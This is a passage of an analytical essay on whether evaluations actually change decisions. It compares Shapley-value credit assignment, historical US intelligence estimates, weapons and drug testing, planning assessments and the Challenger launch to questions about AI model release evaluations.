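A funder deciding whether to pay for another evaluation needs to know what difference it would make. If an incident and government pressure have already persuaded the cautious company to delay, a bad result would not change its decision, even though the result's Shapley value would be 1/3. If the funder must decide earlier, when an incident and pressure each have a probability of 1/2, a bad result would change the cautious company's decision a quarter of the time and the reluctant company's three-quarters of the time. These are the probabilities of both necessity and sufficiency in the earlier table. The funder must also allow for the chance that the evaluation finds nothing wrong, or that another team would have found the same problem.

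Someone who wants to divide praise or a prize after a release is delayed may prefer to give each contributor a share of the credit. If two evaluators each did essential work, both can truthfully say that the delay would not have happened without them. A funder who adds up their claims will count one delay twice. The topic page *Shapley values* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good effectively, recommends this way of assigning shares partly because it corrects such double counting.

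In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) argues that the Shapley value is also generally a better measure of impact than counterfactual impact. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus. If each would have done so without the other, neither had any counterfactual impact, but Shapley values give each half the credit. In another example, ten people copy and release a harmful AI model. If any one of them had held back, the other nine would still have released it, so no individual made a difference, yet the group did 10 million units of harm. The Shapley value assigns 1 million units to each person. This is a useful answer to a developer that disclaims all responsibility for a dangerous release because its rivals would have made one anyway.

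Sempere also thinks counterfactual reasoning can lead to bad decisions. For example, two donors with $1,000 each can together fund a project worth 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If both choose the joint project, each can claim all 15 units, because the project needed both gifts. That looks better to each donor than 10, but the total good is 15 instead of 20. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so donors who compare Shapley values would choose the better plan.

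But both donors have calculated correctly. Once one has committed $1,000 to the joint project, the other does more good by joining (15 units in total) than by funding a separate project and leaving the joint one underfunded (10 units). The donors need to talk before they commit, which they could do without Shapley values.

Sempere offers an informal proof that people who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together do the most good per dollar. This isn't true when they can duplicate each other's work. Suppose two teams can each test a model for hacking ability, and either would find everything, which is worth 10. Each could instead test the model's biological abilities, which is worth 4 and costs the same. The best plan is for one team to do each test, for a total of 14. If both test hacking, the total is 10 and each team has a Shapley value of 5. Neither would switch to biology,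 where its Shapley value would be 4. A team that maximised the difference it made would switch, because the second hacking test adds nothing.

Shapley values also depend on who counts as a contributor, even when the events are the same. If we add the reluctant company's executives as a fourth contributor, because their agreement was necessary for the delay, the bad result's share falls from 2/3 to 5/12. If we instead split the government pressure into a senator's letter and a call from the White House, either of which would have been enough, the bad result's share rises to 3/4. Sempere finds the same effect in an invented vaccination campaign, in which a charity's reminders persuade more people to use government clinics. The charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, and about 45,000 if it counts as ten essential agencies.

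The usual calculation also ignores what happened first. Sempere sees this as a strength because it removes the temptation to wait and make the contribution that completes a project. In a case of preemption, though, the calculation would give half the credit for Monday's cancellation to the government order that never went out. We could leave the order out of the list of contributors, but we would first need another way to decide that it was not a cause.

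The calculation is difficult for large groups because the number of combinations doubles with each new contributor. With three causes the arithmetic is easy, but we still need to know what the company would have done in each of eight combinations, only one of which occurred. We need to know about only one other combination to apply the but-for test to the bad result.

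## What the history of intelligence estimates shows

Historians can sometimes find out what a leader would have done without a particular piece of advice, because governments keep minutes, cables and draft plans and eventually make many of them public. American intelligence estimates have one of the longest such records. An estimate is the intelligence agencies' formal judgement about something they can't know for certain, such as what a rival government will do next. Like people who test an AI model, the analysts who write estimates give their findings to someone with more authority, who may already have a plan.

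How much an intelligence estimate contributes to a decision, like how much an evaluation contributes to a release decision, depends on what leaders had already decided and whether they learned anything new from it. It may also depend on whether the public saw the estimate. Most of the people who later described an estimate's effect had a reputation to protect, so their accounts may be unreliable.

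### How close analysts should get to policy

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who ran the CIA's estimates office from 1952 to 1967, set out the standard American view in his 1949 book *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*. He wanted analysts to serve policymakers without joining them. As Davis recounts in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, Kent pictured analysts standing behind the policymakers "with the book open at the right page". They could compare courses of action if asked, but not recommend one. Kent accepted that intelligence was useless if ignored, and thought too much distance from policymakers was more dangerous than too little. But he saw no cure for analysts bending their conclusions to suit a boss, so he wanted them to have their own organisation.

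Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly worked in intelligence, objected in a review the same year. He thought Kent treated the future "as a tape all printed up inside a machine", which analysts only had to read out. Kendall wanted them to help elected leaders change events. For example, he wanted analysts to list what would determine whether General de Gaulle came to power, and which of those things outsiders could influence, rather than predict that he would come to power in six months. In *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong*, Brown (2020) asks whether Kent's emphasis on academic objectivity has made intelligence less influential.

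Kent later decided that analysts should aim to be relevant and credible rather than influential, so that a leader who overruled them would at least feel uncomfortable. He warned that analysts who strive for influence come to look like one more faction in the policy debate, and then nobody believes them.

### Why good analysis may change little

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that major intelligence failures result mainly from the psychology of the leaders who read intelligence estimates, rather than from analysts missing relevant data. Leaders often dismiss correct estimates. Betts also doubted the usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or always presenting the worst case, because they demand time that leaders don't have or create new problems while solving old ones.

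The historical record may exaggerate how often leaders are at fault, because the warnings that proved correct get most of the attention. The same is true of overruled warnings about AI models. Successful warnings are also hard to count. If analysts predict an invasion and the enemy calls it off because the threatened government reinforced its border, the prediction will look wrong even though it helped prevent the attack.

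Robert Jervis, another political scientist, thought conflict between leaders and analysts was unavoidable. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* summarises his 2010 article on the subject, which describes presidents of every party struggling to lead confidently in an ambiguous world. A president has to persuade legislators, allies and voters that a policy will work, and analysts often supply reasons to doubt it. Jervis didn't simply side with the analysts, because they, like leaders, interpret new evidence in the light of what they already believe.

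Stephen Marrin, who studies intelligence analysis, proposed a simpler explanation in 2017. Leaders and their staff assess foreign events for themselves, so the agencies repeat a step in the decision. The agencies' assessment is redundant if it matches the leaders' own, and leaders prefer their own if it doesn't.

Marrin's explanation best fits leaders who already have a view. Kent imagined three officials reading the same estimate. The first agrees with it and thinks it unnecessary, and the second disagrees and attacks it. The third has only a layman's knowledge of the country but helps make the decision, and Kent noted that the president is often in this position. An estimate may persuade the third official, or at least force the second to argue better.

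Paul Pillar, who oversaw American analysis of the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, accepts that estimates seldom determine major policy. According to *In Defense of Irrelevance*, a review of his later book in the CIA's journal, he believes intelligence is mostly useful for carrying out a strategy leaders have already chosen. If so, analysts could have little effect on whether a country goes to war but a large effect on how it fights. The strongest evidence against his view is the 2007 estimate on Iran, because a president said it had removed one of his main options.

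### Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began sending large military shipments to Cuba. On 19 September the heads of the American intelligence agencies approved a secret estimate, which the CIA later released in part as *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). The agencies concluded that the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They wrote that installing medium- and intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Cuba would bring the Soviets considerable military advantages, but judged it unlikely because it would involve far more risk than the Soviets had accepted before.

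The estimate mostly confirmed what officials already thought. On 13 September President Kennedy had warned publicly that the United States would act if Cuba gained the capacity to attack it. John McCone, the head of the CIA, was more worried. On 16 September, from his honeymoon in France, he cabled his deputy that they should study the possibility that the Soviets would bring in missiles secretly while Cuban air defences kept American planes away. JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962* quotes the cable. A reply two days later, published by the State Department as *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, noted that top officials knew the new air defences could hide such developments.

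On 14 October a U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites in western Cuba. Analysts identified them the next day, and Kennedy saw the pictures on the morning of the 16th. He announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

The photographs left open how Kennedy should respond. His advisers first leaned towards bombing the sites, and they argued for days about air strikes, invasion and blockade. Without the photographs, they would not have had that argument in October. Khrushchev had planned to reveal the missiles himself in November, when more of them would have been ready to fire, so the flight probably gave Kennedy several weeks in which he had better options. The effect also depended on Kennedy's public promise in September to act against offensive weapons, which made the photographs hard for him to ignore.

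The effect of the mistaken estimate is less clear. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) admits that his office "came down on the wrong side" but doubts that a better estimate would have made much difference. Before 14 October, the agencies had collected well over a thousand reports from people in Cuba. An internal CIA inquiry found eight that could be related to the missiles, and Kent thought that at most three of those should have made analysts reconsider. None of the three had arrived by 19 September, the date of the estimate. He wrote that a revised estimate in early October might have noted a new uncertainty, but he very much doubted that it would have persuaded senior officials to take emergency action.

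Kent was defending his own office, and some of his reasoning is too generous to it. He wrote that the analysts missed the Soviet decision because they couldn't believe Khrushchev would make such a mistake, and he took Khrushchev's later retreat as a kind of vindication. The Los Angeles Times (1992) drew a harsher conclusion from a CIA seminar held 30 years after the crisis, reporting that the agencies didn't recognize the significance of the build-up until it was almost too late for Kennedy to respond.

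Historians also disagree about why the discovery took so long. For about five weeks before 14 October, U-2s avoided long flights over the Cuban interior because officials feared that the new air defences would shoot one down and cause a diplomatic crisis. Some historians mainly blame this political caution, and others mainly blame the analysts' assumptions. The two may have reinforced each other. The estimate may have had its largest effect on decisions about these flights, since officials would have had a stronger reason to risk a plane if the agencies had judged missiles likely.

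The reports helped here even though none was convincing alone. Some described a closely guarded area near San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, and helped planners choose the U-2's route on 14 October.

### Vietnam, 1963 to 1968

The main study of how American leaders used intelligence on Vietnam is *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* (1998) by Harold Ford, a former staff chief of the CIA's estimates office. In each of the three episodes it covers, leaders set the analysts' views aside in a different way.

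In February 1963 the estimates office drafted an assessment of South Vietnam's war against communist guerrillas that listed serious weaknesses in the South Vietnamese army and government. McCone rejected the draft and told the analysts to consult the people he thought knew Vietnam best, the senior generals and officials running the war. They were optimistic, and their views replaced the pessimistic ones before the estimate reached the US president. The version that the agencies approved in April stated that communist progress "has been blunted and that the situation is improving". Three weeks later, government forces killed Buddhist protesters in Hue, and in November South Vietnam's president was killed in a coup.

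The second episode is Lyndon Johnson's decision to enter the Vietnam War on a large scale. Officials often justified the war by arguing that if South Vietnam fell to communism, its neighbours would follow like a row of dominoes. In June 1964 Kent's office told McCone that no other country in the region was likely to fall quickly, except possibly Cambodia. Many CIA analysts also doubted that bombing North Vietnam would break its leaders' will. Johnson began sustained bombing in March 1965 and had committed large ground forces by the summer. The agency was divided, though. McCone wanted much heavier bombing and warned that without it, ground troops would get stuck in a war they couldn't win.

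In 1967 CIA analysts believed that communist forces in South Vietnam, including part-time village militias, numbered close to 500,000. The US military command in Saigon insisted on a figure below 300,000 and wanted to leave the militias out. Its deputy commander warned in a cable that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from a higher number, just when the command was trying to show progress. Richard Helms, by then head of the CIA, gave way, and the November estimate left the militias out. At the end of January 1968 communist forces attacked cities across the country in the Tet Offensive.

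Ford took part in some of these events, and the CIA published his study, so he had reasons to make the analysts look wise. But he relied on documents from the time, and he portrayed McCone and Helms, who both headed the agency, unfavorably.

He also describes a case where intelligence seems to have mattered. In late March 1968 a CIA official, George Carver, gave a bleak briefing to a group of elder statesmen advising Johnson, then repeated it to Johnson himself. On 31 March Johnson announced that he would limit the bombing, seek talks and not run for re-election. Vice President Hubert Humphrey later told Carver that the briefing had profoundly affected policy. Humphrey may have given it too much credit, because Tet had already shocked the country, Johnson's new defence secretary had turned against escalation, and a challenger had nearly beaten Johnson in a primary election.

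The larger disagreement is about whether the earlier pessimism was new to policymakers. Leslie Gelb and Betts argued in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) that presidents mostly knew their chances were poor and escalated because they were unwilling to lose. If so, Johnson would have learned little from a more forceful estimate in 1964. To decide differently, he would have needed a different view of how defeat would hurt him politically, and the CIA wasn't supposed to advise him on American politics, a limit Kendall had complained about in 1949.

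### Iraq, 2002

American leaders were planning for war in Iraq well before intelligence agencies wrote their estimate of Iraqi weapons. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that President George W. Bush asked for a war plan in November 2001. In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney said publicly that there was no doubt Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for an estimate in September, and the agencies finished it on 1 October. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most judged that it was also rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Congress voted to authorise force ten days later, and the invasion began in March 2003.

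Pillar (2006), in *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, argues that bad intelligence did not cause the war, even though its main conclusions were wrong. He found it most remarkable that intelligence "played so small a role" in such an important decision. The Clinton administration and most Western governments had also believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but many of them thought that inspections and sanctions could contain it. Because Bush shared their belief but chose a different policy, Pillar thinks the policy came from a wish to reshape the politics of the Middle East. Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006) highlights his statement that no one in the administration asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war.

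Pillar had an obvious interest in this account, because he had coordinated assessments of Iraq and the account makes their errors less important. Bush's defenders had the opposite interest. According to War Is Crime's *Ex-CIA Official Faults Use of Data on Iraq*, they said that the president had reasonably relied on the intelligence he was given, which moves the blame to the agencies. Neither side's testimony can settle the matter, so the timing of Bush's decision is more useful evidence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence* calls Pillar's charge that the administration used intelligence to justify an earlier decision "only partially plausible", but notes that, on Woodward's account, Bush appears to have decided early.

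Some historians date the decision later. Melvyn Leffler argues in *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023) that Bush was afraid of another attack, hoped for much of 2002 that threats would make Saddam give way, and turned to war only when they seemed to have failed. If Leffler is right, the belief that Iraq had dangerous weapons mattered more than Pillar allows. But Bush and Cheney held that belief before the October estimate, so the estimate could still have contributed very little to their decision.

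The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes might have mattered more to Congress, which voted after the agencies had finished it, but few legislators seem to have read it. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary of the document, which was more than 90 pages long. The full text contained dissents, including the State Department analysts' view that the evidence didn't show a revived nuclear weapons programme. Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, read it and voted against the war. Others had attended briefings or read the version that the CIA published on 4 October, which left out many of the doubts.

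Jervis concluded that the intelligence agencies should have been much less certain, but that a careful reading of the evidence would still have suggested that Iraq probably had some weapons. Such an estimate probably would not have stopped Bush from going to war. In a Council on Foreign Relations discussion titled *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, Pillar was asked how the analysis would have differed without political pressure. He said that the basic judgements about weapons would have been the same, but the emphasis and caveats would have changed. He described the pressure as indirect. Nobody ordered analysts to change their conclusions, but managers approved drafts that suited the administration more easily than drafts that didn't.

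The agencies were right on other questions, but those judgments had no more effect. They never judged that Iraq had anything close to an alliance with al-Qaeda. In January 2003 they also produced two assessments of what would follow an invasion. The National Interest's *Sometimes the CIA is Right* describes both as gloomy and reports that it was already clear by then that the administration was going to war and didn't welcome contrary analysis. The assessments came too late to affect the decision to invade, though they could have improved the plans for governing Iraq afterwards.

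### Iran, 2007

On 3 December 2007 the US government published the main conclusions of a new intelligence estimate on Iran. US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. Two years earlier they had told the government, also with high confidence, that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons. President Bush had been seeking stronger sanctions and had refused to rule out an attack.

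In his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), Bush wrote that the estimate "tied my hands on the military side". He asked how he could have explained bombing the nuclear facilities of a country that his own intelligence agencies said had no active weapons programme. He also complained that the estimate had weakened his diplomacy.

Presidents rarely admit so directly that their own analysts constrained them, and Bush clearly resented it. But the account in his memoir also gave him a convenient explanation for leaving the Iranian problem to his successor. He had other reasons not to attack, some of which he listed himself, including doubts that bombing would work and the harm it might do to the new government in Iraq. His defence secretary, Robert Gates, and senior military commanders opposed another war. Bush had not decided to attack before the estimate, so it may have removed an option he was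 unlikely to choose. The estimate's effect on diplomacy was also limited, since the UN Security Council approved further sanctions in March 2008.

Some critics thought the analysts had set out to prevent a war, and FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) notes that the controversy over Iran convinced some observers that the agencies were deliberately trying to constrain policy. This is less likely because Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, had announced in October 2007 that the agencies would not normally publish such conclusions. The analysts therefore wrote for a small group of officials, who would know that Iran was still enriching uranium and that enrichment is the hardest part of making a bomb. A footnote explained that "nuclear weapons program" meant weapons design and secret enrichment, not Iran's declared facilities, but newspaper readers mostly saw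 that the program had stopped.

### Why an observation is easier to believe

Policymakers have long preferred facts to estimates. Roger Hilsman, who interviewed scores of them in the 1950s, found that they were much more grateful for facts from intelligence officers than for estimates. War on the Rocks' *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* gives one reason. Analysts are usually junior and anonymous, while senior officials have often spent years dealing with the foreign leaders and have risen because people trust their judgement. These officials have little reason to defer to the opinion of an analyst they don't know, but they may still learn something new from a photograph the analyst shows them.

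The two kinds of statement also differ in what they are about. Kent distinguished between facts the analysts know, facts somebody else knows, such as how many bombers the Soviet air force has, and matters nobody knows yet. An estimate of what Khrushchev will do next year belongs in the last group, because Khrushchev may not have decided. A reader who dislikes the estimate can always find a different interpretation of the same evidence. By 15 October 1962, deciding whether there were missiles in Cuba no longer required judging Khrushchev's intentions, and anyone who still doubted they were there could ask for another reconnaissance flight.

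An observation also makes it easier to act before any harm occurs. Pillar said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Americans take expensive and risky measures only after a disaster, not in response to a warning. His example was New Orleans, where the government cut spending on flood defences despite many predictions of a flood, then found $60 billion after Hurricane Katrina. The Cuban photographs are an exception, because they had much of the persuasive effect of a disaster but arrived while there was still time to prevent one.

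Even so, an observation needs interpretation. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later wrote that the pictures looked to him like only a field cleared for a farm or the basement of a house. He had to take the experts' word that they showed missiles. The experts used technical documents from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West. His material informed many of the assessments collected in the CIA's *Cuban Missile Crisis 1962*.

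A picture can therefore persuade people of something false. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, showed the UN Security Council satellite images of Iraqi bunkers and of trucks he described as decontamination vehicles, a sign of chemical weapons. Later inquiries found that the trucks could have had an innocent use, such as carrying water. The images were real, but analysts had interpreted them in light of what they already believed. Pillar complained that officials had also chosen individual reports that supported the case for war and presented them without the analysts' judgement of what they meant. Such fragments may convince leaders more than a careful estimate does, because they look like facts.

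### What publication adds

A published estimate can constrain a leader who doesn't believe it. Bush knew the conclusion about Iran before the public did. If the estimate had stayed secret, he could have told his advisers that Iran's continuing enrichment mattered more than the halt in weapons design, and he might well have been right. Because it was published, he would also have had to convince Congress, the allies and the voters. By his own account, the difficulty was explaining an attack to other people, not justifying it to himself.

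Secrecy can also be useful. Kennedy kept the Cuban photographs secret for six days, which gave his advisers time to move away from their initial preference for an air strike. If newspapers had published the photographs on 16 October, he would have been under pressure to act before he had compared the options. After he announced the blockade, the American ambassador showed enlarged photographs to the Security Council, and the Soviet Union could no longer plausibly deny that the missiles existed.

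Publishing an estimate gives it more influence, whether or not it is accurate. The public version of the estimate on Iraq was more confident than the secret one and helped the administration argue for war. The prospect of publicity can also change what analysts are allowed to conclude, as it did in 1967, when the command in Saigon worried about how reporters would treat a higher count of enemy forces. Wording that suits a few specialists may also mislead other readers. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the 2007 estimate on Iran, later said that his analysts would have presented its conclusions differently if they had been writing for the public.

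## What tests of weapons, drugs and public projects show

Presidents are free to ignore an intelligence estimate, but governments require some other kinds of evidence before certain decisions. The Pentagon must test a major weapon before buying the full quantity, and a drug company must test a drug before selling it. These rules are decades old, so auditors and researchers have had time to study what the tests changed.

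### The Sergeant York gun

American weapons go through two main kinds of test. Developmental tests check a weapon against its technical specifications. In operational tests, typical military users try it under realistic conditions.

In 1983 Congress required the Pentagon to set up an independent office to oversee operational tests. The U.S. Code section *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* now bars a major weapon from going beyond "low-rate initial production", a limited early run, until its initial operational testing is complete. According to *Weapons Acquisition* (1994), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, the office's director must also report whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. This report must come before the decision to start full production, but it need not be favourable.

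The Sergeant York, an Army gun meant to protect troops from helicopters and low-flying aircraft, was an early case for the new office. It had been performing badly for years. According to testimony by GAO, a check that began in November 1981 showed that the maker had not corrected faults known since the Army chose the design. A seven-month reliability test could not go ahead as planned because the prototypes weren't fit for it. In *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (January 1983), GAO advised the Army to demonstrate that the gun was reliable before using its option to buy more, but the Army kept buying it.

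Congress then said it would release further money only if the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, certified that the gun met its contract specifications, Time reported. The new office monitored the next tests, and its director, Jack Krings, concluded that the gun was "not operationally effective in adequately protecting friendly forces". Weinberger cancelled the gun on 27 August 1985, after the Army had bought 65 of a planned 618.

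Weinberger gave the operational tests as his reason, saying they had shown that the gun couldn't cope with the growing Soviet threat and that its small advantages over existing weapons weren't worth the extra cost. The maker, Ford Aerospace, replied that the gun had met the Army's contractual specifications, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. Both statements could be true, because a gun can meet its specifications and still lack the range it needs in combat. Weinberger suggested that the cannons had never had the range to hit Soviet helicopters armed with modern missiles.

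Weeks before the cancellation, Krings wrote to a congressional critic of the gun that the live firing at target aircraft in New Mexico had "significant" limitations, according to the Los Angeles Times. Budget pressure, as well as the test results, may have contributed to the cancellation. The Christian Science Monitor's *Scrapping the York gun* put the saving at $3 billion and noted that Weinberger had to trim weapons spending because Congress and the public were resisting a larger military budget.

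Even so, the 1985 result probably changed the decision. The Army had kept buying the gun through several years of bad news, so the default was to continue. But by 1985 an independent office reported the result, and the money would stop unless Weinberger personally certified the gun. A tight budget would have made him more willing to cancel it, but without the bad result he could have certified it.

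### Buying before the tests are finished

Two days after the cancellation, Weinberger defended the practice of buying weapons before testing ends. He called a slower process "a luxury of time" the country didn't have when the need was so great. An unnamed congressional source told the Los Angeles Times that under this system the military had bought half the units by the time it held an operational test.

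Nine years later GAO reached much the same conclusion, drawing on more than 100 of its earlier reports. Early production is supposed to supply weapons for testing and start up a factory line. But neither the law nor Pentagon policy stated how much testing had to come first, or when a bad result should stop production. GAO found that early production rarely stopped or slowed much once it began, so the decision to start it was in many cases the "de-facto" decision to buy. For one air-to-air missile, the original plan was to make 810 during two years of early production, but the military made more than 4,100 over six years.

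GAO listed 20 examples, and four of them show how differently things could turn out:

| Weapon | Position when operational tests reported | Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force quick-reaction radar jammer | All 65 bought, for $256 million | Poor performance | 24 fitted to aircraft, then switched off a year later |
| Navy T-45A training jet | One year into early production | Unsafe, and not effective for carrier flying | New engine, new wings and a modified rudder |
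| Army heavy trucks with a palletised load system | Early production under way | Not suitable for service | Full production approved anyway |
| Navy self-protection jammer | 95 bought | Failed its required tests | $2 billion programme ended |

The first jammer's tests came too late to affect the purchase. They could only help the Air Force decide whether to use what it already owned. Each batch bought early leaves fewer options open, which makes a test result less useful. The trucks were different because the Army still had most of them left to buy and chose to continue.

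Earlier testing would have helped, but it didn't guarantee that problems would be fixed before production. Eight of the 20 weapons had gone through some operational testing before production began, and the services started production without correcting the problems the tests had found. GAO picked its examples to illustrate a fault, so they can't show how often tests were ignored. The Pentagon accepted that much of the information was factual but questioned the size of the problem. It also warned that fixed limits on early production could cause expensive gaps in production.

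### Expert votes on drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. Before deciding, it can consult a committee of outside experts, who usually vote, but it doesn't have to follow the vote.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) compared advisory committees' votes with the FDA's final actions for all 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015. The FDA went against its advisers 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those disagreements it was stricter than the committee. But RAPS, a professional body for people who work in regulation, quotes Zhang as saying that the FDA departed from the advice in 13 of 27 meetings on safety measures for products already on sale, such as new warnings, and that in 12 of those 13 it failed to take a recommended safety action within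 a year.

An agreement rate of 78% does not by itself show that the committees influence the FDA, because the agency's own reviewers read the same trial data and may reach the same view independently. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found even closer agreement, 88% of 298 votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. They suggest that the committees may persuade the FDA, that they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or that the FDA may organise them in a way that favours the answer it wants.

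Two invented agencies show how little the rate reveals. Each takes 100 decisions after a committee vote.

| | Already agreed with the committee | Changed its mind to match the vote | Overruled the vote | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | 60 | 28 | 12 | 88% |
| Agency B | 85 | 3 | 12 | 88% |

The vote changed 28 decisions at the first agency and 3 at the second. To tell the two agencies apart, a researcher would need to know what each one thought before the vote.

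Disagreement can also be misleading. Daval and colleagues counted a negative vote on a new drug as overruled if the FDA had approved the drug by November 2022, which it had in 20 of 60 cases. But approval took a median of 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one, and new evidence may have arrived in the meantime. If a company spent that time running the trial the committee had wanted, the vote had a large effect even though it is counted as overruled.

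How often the FDA appears to follow its advisers also depends on when the outcomes are counted. One year after the advisers' vote, the FDA had followed 85% of positive votes on new drugs and 88% of negative ones. By November 2022, the figures were 97% and 67%. This difference in timing probably explains much of why Zhang and colleagues, who used a one-year limit, found the FDA stricter than its advisers, while Daval and colleagues found it more lenient. Similarly, someone counting AI release decisions in October 2026 would record GPT-6.1 Astra as withheld, but in December they would record an improved version released after a short delay.

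The FDA also chooses which questions to send to a committee. It held 50 meetings of its drug committees in 2012 but only 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the share of new drugs going before a committee prior to approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The decline may have resumed in 2025, when all the FDA's committees together held only 11 meetings by early November, compared with 38 in 2024, according to the consumer publication Worst Pills, Best Pills. The FDA agreed with its committees at a fairly steady rate up to 2021, but they could still have lost much of their influence because it consulted them less often.

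### Planning decisions and government regulations

Researchers have asked decision-makers whether they would have decided differently without an environmental assessment. In Britain, the developer of a large project, such as a quarry or a power station, may have to submit a study of its likely environmental effects before the local planning authority decides whether to allow it. Wood and Jones (1997), in *The Effect of Environmental Assessment on UK Local Planning Authority Decisions*, examined 40 such decisions by reading the documents and interviewing planners, developers and consultants.

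In *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004), 35% of planning officers said the assessment had a substantial or considerable influence on their recommendation. When asked what would have happened without it, only one officer (3%) thought the authority would have made the opposite decision. 47% said the assessment had made no difference to the decision, and 50% said the decision would have been the same but the assessment had brought other benefits, such as information the authority could use to set conditions on the project.

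The difference between 35% and 3% is a reason to be careful when an executive says that tests informed a release. An officer can sincerely feel that a report strongly influenced her and also believe that she would have approved the project without it. She may also remember the report as more influential than it was. Wood and Jones noticed that when officers claimed more than a marginal influence, their own written summaries of the case didn't reflect it.

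A Dutch government study of ten projects, which Cashmore and colleagues also describe, used three kinds of evidence for the same decisions. Researchers found an effect on the decision in two cases from the project documents, in four by reconstructing the events, and in six by asking the people involved. Documents can miss a real influence because nobody writes down every conversation, so the true number may be anywhere from two to six. A study of AI releases based on company statements would be using the third method, which found an effect most often.

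Environmental assessment affected the design of projects more than decisions to permit them. In the British sample, about two-thirds of the projects changed before or after the developer submitted the environmental report. Across several studies, most of these changes were minor, and they rarely affected something as basic as the location. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably repairing a model's filters before launch. Cashmore and colleagues add that an environmental assessment system may also deter developers from proposing the worst projects, an effect that cannot be measured by studying only submitted projects.

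Since 1981 American presidents have required agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of each major new rule. In *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, Hahn and Tetlock (2008) reviewed the research on whether the requirement had made rules better and found only anecdotal evidence that it had.

A study by Farrow covered 69 rules that agencies proposed between 1967 and 1991. If economic analysis had influenced these decisions, the government should have rejected the rules that cost the most per life saved. But the rejected rules cost only slightly more per life saved than the adopted ones, and the final rules did no better on this measure than the proposals. Morgenstern asked economists about twelve environmental rules they had worked on. They all said that the analysis had improved the rule, lowering costs in all twelve cases and increasing benefits in five. But they were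 judging their own work, and some added that the analysis had settled details without changing how anyone saw the problem.

The US rule limiting lead in petrol is an exception. The Reagan administration took office in 1981 intending to drop the rule, but tightened it after analysts estimated that less lead would save more than $18 billion through lower blood pressure in adults alone, at a cost of under $2 billion. Christopher DeMuth, the official in charge of the review, later said that the analysis had persuaded everyone. This is better evidence of influence than most AI releases offer, because the administration had first planned to do the opposite, and it had not adopted that plan to make the analysts look good.

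Analysis can strongly affect a few decisions even if its average effect is weak. If it reverses one decision in 40, the effect will hardly show up in a sample of 69 rules, but the analysis may still be worth paying for. Hahn and Tetlock put the cost of analysing and reviewing a major rule at roughly $720,000, and a better rule can be worth billions. They also suspect, but can't prove, that agencies drop some bad ideas because they know an analysis is coming.

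The poor quality of the analyses is another explanation for their small effect. Of 74 American analyses in one study, 69% gave no figure for net benefits, the number a decision-maker would most want. The research therefore shows the effect of economic analysis as agencies practised it, and is weaker evidence of what good analysis could do.

### The evening before the Challenger launch

Whether a warning is overruled may depend less on the strength of the evidence than on who has to prove what. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Unusual cold was forecast, and they feared it would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. They wanted to wait until the O-rings were at least as warm as on the coldest earlier launch, 53°F (12°C).

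NASA managers criticized the evidence, which did have weaknesses. For example, gas had also got past a seal on a warm day. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer privately, overruled their engineers and told NASA that it could launch. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people on board died.

Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. Roger Boisjoly, one of its engineers, told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that the meeting before the launch had reversed this rule, so the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe. They couldn't prove it, but under the usual rule the same patchy evidence would have been enough to keep the shuttle on the ground.

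Better analysis might have helped too. The discussion that evening concentrated on flights with damaged seals and left out those without damage. The commission later examined all the flights and found damage on all four launches below 65°F, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones.

AI developers have used both rules. Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out a danger, which is how NASA's reviews were meant to work. The testers who had misgivings about OpenAI's GPT-4o update were more like the Thiokol engineers, because the launch was going ahead unless they could make a case against it.

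### How organisations use evaluations

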